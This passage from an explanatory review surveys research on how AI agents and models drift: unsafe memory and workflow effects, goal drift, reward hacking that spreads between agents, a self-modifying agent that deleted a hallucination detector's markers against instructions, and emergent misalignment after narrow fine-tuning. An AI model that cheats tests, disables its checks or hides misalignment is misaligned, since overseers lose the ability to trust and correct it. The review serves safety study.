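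The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. A new agent would presumably fail in the same way, so the fault was there from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash could often detect the danger but did not look for it unless told to. Its refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5% when the instructions told agents to check whether a project was safe.

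An automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find the workflow, or sequence of steps, that solved the most programming problems. The resulting workflow made three separate attempts and then chose the best. It refused only 5.6% of harmful requests, compared with 36.3% for a single attempt. The selection step favored detailed answers, and complete malware is more detailed than a refusal.

Most of that drop may come from making three attempts at each request. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, independently of the others, all three end in refusal only 4.8% of the time. Refusals of the same request are probably not independent, but the calculation shows that a system can become much less safe even when the model responds to each call as it did before.

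The table shows what happened when the researchers added a short warning, such as one telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (coding strategies) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (past cases and feedback) | Unsafe actions, average across models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
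| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The warnings helped but did not restore the original behaviour. Deleting the notes or going back to the old workflow would restore it, because the model itself has not changed.

The fourth way was self-training, which does change the weights. Several models trained on tasks they had made up, and all became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. In a run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. An agent that operated a computer lost its tendency to avoid phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. These results don't show how agents with frozen weights behave, but they suggest that freezing the weights removes one source of drift.

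### Keeping a goal through a long task

Shao and colleagues mostly measured safety, and an agent can become less safe without changing its goal. Arike and colleagues tested goals more directly, using a simulated investment fund.

In tests of four models from 2024, emails and news articles favouring a rival goal produced drift scores between 0.25 and 0.93, out of a maximum of 1, when the instructions simply stated the intended goal. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness caused more drift than blunt demands did.

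In a harder version, the agent had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to its final goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it did not always sell the ones it already had. All the models were worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones.

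To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. The researchers then restored the messages the agents had received but replaced every reply with the same nonsense sentence. The more nonsense replies the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. This suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

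Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the profit goal in an agent's instructions with the emissions goal halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while a version of the same Claude model that reasoned at length before acting switched to the new goal.

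Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to put the sickest first. Most models that took over from a drifting agent recovered better in this setting. The simpler task may explain the difference, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations, including the models' own preferences between the two goals.

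An agent's preferences seem to affect which way it drifts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and a series of 12 tasks. Some rules favoured security or privacy, and others favoured speed, convenience or usefulness. The researchers also put comments in the code with arguments against the agent's rule. When the rule was to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and did so every time from the ninth task on. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, since it drifted away from privacy under pressure.

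The drift therefore came from a preference for security that training had already given GPT-5 mini, not from a new value. The comments gradually made that preference outweigh the instruction. Some people might welcome this drift, but Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone able to edit the code could exploit it, for example by inventing a security problem to stop an agent from following a legitimate order.

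Long tasks can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with goals. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it enters a "meltdown" and rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly related to how full the context is.

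### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams also read what other agents have written. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. An agent can pass that test only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

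When Vaid ran gpt-5.6-luna agents alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap could arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, so agents working on those problems would be more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat themselves. But when Vaid planted the cheats, a single accepted one still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

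The 44% is high because the team instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents had this sentence and no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. A company could easily write such a sentence without meaning to encourage cheating.

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both. When the file also recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. But 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, which suggests that the example also mattered.

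Vaid tested whether the habit lasted by giving agents a second problem with an empty file. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit therefore depended mostly on the conversation, and little of it passed through the notes.

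The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, with no labels showing what the system had accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When they gave warnings, the share was kept to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The cheating on the first problem spread, but it was not goal drift, which has to last.

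The weights also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that some frozen models resist a context that leads others to cheat, though with 84 trials Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

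### Agents that rewrite their own software

A language model needs other software to act as an agent, such as programs that let it open files and run tests. An agent that can edit this software can change a great deal about itself while the model's weights stay fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent of this kind. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

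It starts with one simple agent in an archive. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because their descendants may perform better. The best agent's ancestry includes two drops in performance, similar to those on the path to EQU in Avida.

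Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, to make several attempts, and to use a model to choose the best one. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19% and the best evolved agent scored 59.5%. The improvement was therefore in the software and did not depend on one set of weights.

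Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in which the model wrote that it had run a tool and described the results when it hadn't run anything. To detect this, the researchers had the software write markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer catch it. Another agent reduced the fault honestly and got a lower score.

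This resembles the evolved program that deleted the stored answers, except that here a language model wrote the change after reading an instruction not to. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such gaming was more common when the agents could see the code. This is one documented case from an experiment with only three test tasks, so it shows that gaming can happen but not how often.

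Several later systems leave less of the process fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by whole family lines, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. Their agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. An improvement procedure developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped with grading mathematics. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used one agent to edit its own instructions and those of a second agent, which designed optimisation methods. After 100 rounds, the resulting methods beat the best human designs in three areas.

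None of these experiments shows endless improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, since they used frozen models, a fixed set of tasks and fixed tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also think the underlying model limits what their system can do. The tests also keep the goal from changing, because an agent that drifted away from coding would score badly and have few descendants. This protection depends on how well the test measures the intended goal, as the deleted markers show.

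### A measurable direction for character

The best evidence that frozen weights limit changes in behaviour comes from models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and study how the point moves when the model's character changes.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a trickster, and asked each character the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each character and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble the usual helpful assistant. The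 paper defines the Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's normal activations and the average for the other characters. This axis points in nearly the same direction as the one that accounted for the most variation.

The main directions in one model were almost identical before and after its makers trained it to be an assistant. That training seems to have moved the model to one region of a space of characters it had already learned from human writing.

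In simulated conversations about coding, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis. They moved away from it when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, a model that had moved far from the assistant end encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. The user's latest message predicted a model's position fairly well, but it hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model was therefore mostly responding to that message, and practical questions could bring it back toward the assistant end.

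Lu and colleagues then limited the movement. Let h be the activations at one layer, v the direction of the axis with length 1, and τ the lowest position they allow. At every token, they replace h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. If the position is above τ, the smaller of the two numbers in the bracket is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula moves the activations along the axis just far enough to reach τ. Applied to several layers at once, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence did not suffer.

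This limits one kind of change, but it makes harmful replies rarer, not impossible. It acts only on how much the model resembles an assistant. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives more harmful replies. The refund assistant might not move along the axis at all, because offering a refund to someone who asked about a parcel is polite, helpful and in character. The three models were fairly small, and none used extended reasoning. Lu and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on the leading models.

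### Were these behaviours in the weights already?

In one sense they must have been, as with the refund assistant, but this is true of every frozen model, whatever it does. A more useful question is how much the context had to add.

Changes in what agents pursue seem to have come mostly from tendencies the models already had. GPT-5 mini drifted towards a preference it already had, and the characters in Lu and colleagues' models existed before assistant training. Some of Vaid's agents cheated without seeing an example. The self-rewriting agents are different because they built their best software over many rounds, and the starting agent had nothing like it. So far, the experiments show that agents can accumulate new abilities outside the weights, but not that they can develop a clearly new goal that way.

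An experiment could test this more directly. The company could start 100 copies of its refund assistant with the same weights and no notes, and give each copy its own customers. For half the copies, customers would give high ratings for refunds, and for the other half, they would give high ratings for quick, accurate answers. If nearly all the copies developed the same few habits whatever the customers rewarded, the weights would be shaping those habits. If the habits followed the rewards, or differed widely between copies with the same rewards, experience would matter more.

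For each habit, the researchers would then look for the shortest instruction that made a fresh assistant behave the same way with new customers. If "Offer refunds freely" were enough, the notes would only have selected something the model could already do. If nothing much shorter than the notes worked, the assistant would have built up something that the weights did not readily supply.

The researchers would also have to check whether the assistant had a new goal. Richard and colleagues note that there is still no agreed way to distinguish goal drift from acceptable adaptation. An assistant may also have lost its original instructions when it summarised its notes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes this case, where the goal is missing from the context, from one where the goal is present but the agent applies it to the wrong thing. They could restore the original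 instructions and see whether the refunds stopped.

If the refunds continued, the company could tell the assistant that customers now give high ratings only for finding lost parcels. An assistant that wanted ratings would then start looking for parcels. The strongest evidence that giving refunds had become a new goal would be if the assistant kept giving them anyway, and wrote the habit back into its notes whenever the company deleted it.

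## Retraining a network whose architecture does not change

The company could also retrain the refund assistant's model, perhaps on the replies that customers rated best. This would change the weights but not the architecture. Shao and colleagues found that several models became less safe after training on tasks the models had made up themselves. Other experiments have measured how much a little retraining can change a model's behaviour, and in which directions it tends to change.

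### How developers retrain a model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with the answers the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that checks the final answer or runs the code.

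Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a great deal of computer memory. *LoRA* (2021) describes a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The weights in one part of a layer form a table W that turns n<sub>in</sub> input numbers into n<sub>out</sub> outputs. Low-rank adaptation replaces W with

W + BA

where B has n<sub>out</sub> rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n<sub>in</sub> columns. The number r is the rank, and it is usually small. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r(n<sub>in</sub> + n<sub>out</sub>) numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. The full table holds n<sub>in</sub> × n<sub>out</sub>.

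A table W with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs contains about 26.2 million numbers. A rank-32 correction to it contains 32 × 10,240 = 327,680 numbers, or 1.25% as many. A rank-1 correction contains only 10,240, or 0.04% as many, and can shift the output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The retrained GPT-4o then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

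Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Another model scored each answer for alignment and for coherence, so that gibberish would not count as misaligned.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code in which the user asked for flaws for a security course. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The course version used nearly the same insecure code, so the flaws alone could not have caused the effect. It depended on the apparent reason for writing them. However, Nadaf did not see this difference in a smaller model with 14 billion weights. After training on the ordinary insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers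 were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the course version.

Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight had this effect, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. After training on bad advice about cars, a model's answer to a request for quick ways to make money included robbing a bank.

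Wang and colleagues also got the effect with reinforcement learning, by having a grader reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a grader gives only a score, which carries far less information than a written example, they suspect that training drew on something already in the model. Some retrained models wrote in their chains of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" or another character with no rules.

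### How small a change is enough

Domingues and colleagues review several studies which found that low-rank corrections can cause emergent misalignment, even at rank 1. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* reports that fine-tuning a single layer can also cause it, although the model became less coherent.

Researchers can make a model misaligned without retraining it, by changing its activations as it runs. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had grown most after training on bad advice. They tested each one by adding its direction v to the activations h at a chosen strength α, giving h + αv. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment seemed to represent a toxic character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned,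 and subtracting it made the retrained models behave better.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this with four open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice never produced more than 35% in any of the four models. Features chosen at random almost never had such an effect. But only a fifth of the features the researchers had selected as likely causes produced any misalignment, so a suspicious-looking feature may have little influence.

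Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before any harmful training by running the same response through an ordinary model twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected the speaker, not the content. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions while the model trained on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without retraining, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so blocking is not yet a practical safeguard.

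The number of weights that change is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. A company that retrains its assistant with a tiny low-rank update cannot assume the new version will behave nearly the same as the old one.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing during pretraining, and training on bad examples strengthens the villainous ones. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that the main directions between characters are nearly the same before and after assistant training. To find out where the harmful features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them, and found many stories about villains and domination. Misalignment did not reliably appear when they fine-tuned models on these documents, but it did when another model first turned the same material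 into requests and answers, so the form of the training text matters as well as its subject.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

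Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a generally evil character. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Telling a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment.

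They also compared the directions associated with misalignment in different retrained models. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made the model more misaligned. A developer therefore could not prevent every case by blocking a single direction.

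In both accounts, the outcome still depends on what the model had learned earlier. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers, even when the activations came from the model after pretraining alone. So retraining can change behaviour greatly, but the starting model makes some changes much easier to produce than others. If Li and colleagues are right, retraining the refund assistant on bad replies would do the most damage in conversations that resemble customer complaints.

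### Newer models

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models, fine-tuning each on 13 harmful data sets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, because 60% is halfway between 20% and the maximum of 100%. Fine-tuning on the same requests with good answers produced shifts near zero.

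| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

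The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least, but Gemma-4-31B still became more deceptive. The models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the relevant questions, so Gemma's shift of 0.425 means a rise of only about 13 to 23 percentage points. Some of Ministral's large shift may come from lost ability, since a less able model gives more wrong answers of every kind.

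Qwen3.8-27B's result may be due to its architecture. Only 16 of its 64 layers use the ordinary form of attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, and the low-rank corrections did not change the equivalent parts of the other 48. If that is the reason, a different kind of retraining might affect the model more. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

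Other researchers doubt that the effect is generally robust. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), small details of the training examples, including answer length, strongly affected whether models became misaligned or recovered.

### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the starting model?

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. It may teach them new ways to solve problems, or it may only make them more likely to use good methods they already had. In the second case, the starting model would limit which strategies training could produce.

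Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems and the starting model solves each 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on one to 90% but lowers it on the other to zero. With one attempt, the starting model scores 5% on average and the trained model scores 45%. With 100 attempts, the starting model scores 99.4%, because its chance of solving each problem at least once is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, while the trained model scores only 50%.

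*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in several families of models. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

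A model could reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics test. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. They concluded that the starting model limits what current reinforcement learning achieves. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new methods.

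The main evidence on the other side came from ProRL, NVIDIA's method for continuing reinforcement learning for much longer. NVIDIA reported that the extra training let models solve problems they could not solve before. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested ProRL's released models against their starting model, allowing thousands of attempts on many of the questions. The second version and the starting model both solved 2,388 questions, while the second version alone solved 48 and the starting model alone solved 175. On a hard task of colouring the points of a network, training raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the starting model solved every question too.

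Wu and colleagues point out that even where the starting model never succeeded, success was still possible, though improbable. The dispute is therefore about effective support, meaning the outputs likely enough to appear in a practical number of attempts.

#### Evidence of new methods

It is hard to know whether a large model's method is new, because nobody can check everything in its training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle in which each step replaces a group of letters with one letter. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model saw only single steps in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter.

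The harder puzzles needed more steps than the model had room to write. The starting model solved none of the puzzles at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could reliably solve such puzzles within 16. It had learned shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused them in new puzzles. Training the model to imitate only its own successful attempts worked less well, because those attempts often included invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning also made steps common in failed attempts less likely.

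The shortcuts were new but combined steps from pretraining, and how well the model learned them depended on how pretraining had presented those steps. With more room, the starting model might have solved some of the harder puzzles without shortcuts. A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, also produced valid shortcuts that the starting model rarely found.

Results on recombination vary between tasks. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve larger problems and build calculations with structures they had not met in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually could not combine them, and accuracy on problems that needed a new kind of strategy stayed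 near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model to choose at random between reasoning forwards from the question and backwards from the answer. Reinforcement learning then taught it which method to use for each type of problem, improving its selection without adding a new strategy.

The amount of training and the choice of problems also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the model from before this training could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each. Much longer training did modestly improve reasoning. *Frontier Learning* (2026) kept adjusting the problems to match the limit of the model's ability, and its models went on improving after models trained by other methods had levelled off.

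#### The dispute in late 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found support for both sides in the same models. After training on mathematics, pass@1024 most often fell, especially on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%.

They also compared the methods that one model used before and after training. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the starting model. On one programming question, the starting model compared every pair of positions, while the trained model often used a faster search. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model lacked a method, because a method with a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt would be missed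 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that changing how often a system chooses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k, so a rise need not mean that training created a new strategy.

By this time, AI systems had proved mathematical results that no person had found. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) also reports that AI agents can solve some open research problems, although they often give up early and rarely rediscover recent solutions without web access. These successes show that training on human writing does not confine a model to what people already know. They don't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, which is about how a trained model compares with its own starting version. No one seems to have published that comparison for the leading theorem-proving models on their new results.

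Reweighting alone could produce such results. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 correct decisions in a row. If the starting model makes each one correctly 90% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is less than one in 10<sup>45</sup>. If training raises the figure to 99.9%, the chance becomes about 37%. The starting model already made each correct decision often, but nobody would have seen it complete the proof. Likewise, an assistant that could carry out each part of a long fraud, but almost never the whole, might become able to do so after training that made each part more reliable. The starting model therefore gives little protection against long harmful plans, even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the methods come from.

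### The pull of pretraining

A retrained model may also move back towards its earlier behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity. They divide it into resistance, a tendency to keep the behaviour learned in pretraining, and rebound, a tendency to return to that behaviour when later training pushes the model towards it. They found that models rebounded faster when they had received more alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its makers intend.

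Their explanation treats training as compression, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Suppose one set of weights has to compress both the pretraining text and the alignment examples, and there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text. A small loss of efficiency on the pretraining text then wastes more space than a big loss on the alignment examples. When something disturbs the weights, the adjustment that wastes the least space is to compress the alignment examples less well. The argument is idealised, since ordinary fine-tuning no longer uses the pretraining text and so does not directly trade off one against the other.

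The experiments fit the prediction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, reports that training a model to undo its alignment consistently produced lower error than training it to become aligned. Larger models also lost their aligned behaviour faster at first, then more slowly.

Inertia of this kind can limit drift. If a bad habit comes from a small amount of late training, a small amount of good training may remove it. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a model. Such a recovery may be less secure than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* also found that models recovered almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour.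 Domingues and colleagues cite another study in which some remedies only hid the misalignment, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

The same inertia can undo training that developers want to keep, because a model's refusals and instruction-following also come from a relatively small amount of training done late. Whether the inertia helps depends on when the model learned the behaviour. The idea that shops should tell customers the truth appears throughout human writing, so pretraining probably supports it. A company's rule that the assistant must check a parcel's tracking record before offering a refund may appear only in the company's fine-tuning examples. If Ji and colleagues are right, further training on other tasks would tend to weaken the company's rule first.

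Developers could try to use inertia by teaching intended behaviour earlier. Vetter and colleagues mention projects that remove harmful material from pretraining text or add examples of good behaviour before fine-tuning begins. This might make bad behaviour less likely or slower to return, but not impossible, since later training can still change the weights.

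## Selection across many copies and repeated changes

A company that uses its refund assistant for years will retrain it many times, run thousands of copies, and discard the versions that behave badly. Discarding versions is a form of selection. If the company's tests are imperfect, selection favours versions that go wrong in ways the tests miss. Nobody seems to have followed an AI system through years of such changes, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and comparisons with biology.

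### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, considers the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if its developers use fixed but unreliable tests to select for alignment.

They imagine a research agent whose attitudes shift as its long-term memory grows, much as notes can change the behaviour of real agents. The developers use lie detectors, which look for signs of dishonesty inside the model, and retrain the agent until the detectors stop firing. Misalignment keeps returning as the memory grows. Each time, the developers correct only the misalignment they can detect, so undetectable misalignment builds up.

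Clymer and colleagues compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room. The pot cools because heat can spread through the room in far more ways than it can stay in the pot. A burner keeps the pot warm until the gas runs out, and tests might similarly keep a model aligned until training has found all their weaknesses. But hidden misalignment is also a very specific state, because the model has to have the wrong goals and still pass every test. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why models would drift towards hidden misalignment rather than away from it.

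The "counting argument" tries to explain this with three claims about the space of possible weights:

- The regions in which a model is secretly and catastrophically misaligned, but does as well in training as an aligned model, are much larger in total than the aligned regions.
- Paths connect the two kinds of region without passing through weights that do much worse in training.
- After many training steps, a model is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

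As far as Clymer and colleagues know, nobody has tested these claims. The argument counts weight settings instead of goals, which avoids the mistake of treating every possible goal as equally likely. But it holds only if all three claims are true. For example, if every path to hidden misalignment made a model worse at its work, training would keep pushing the model back, however large the misaligned regions were.

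The experimental evidence is mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which training on harmless examples undid some of a model's safety training, and work by Cundy and colleagues in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning seems mostly benign. Most of the misalignment that Clymer and colleagues had seen looked like imitation of characters from pretraining text or habits that training had rewarded, rather than goals that had arisen by chance. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current agents.

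They also ran their own small test, in which they trained Llama 3 70B on ordinary instructions that neither encouraged nor discouraged alignment, then gave it dilemmas such as whether to mislead lawmakers to protect its own freedom to operate. Its behaviour hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned with training and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. A reader of the essay commented that if further training breaks a model's fine-tuning, the model should mostly go back to how it behaved after pretraining. This would fit the elasticity that Ji and colleagues reported, and it would mean that drift need not lead to hidden misalignment.

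### How fast a population would drift

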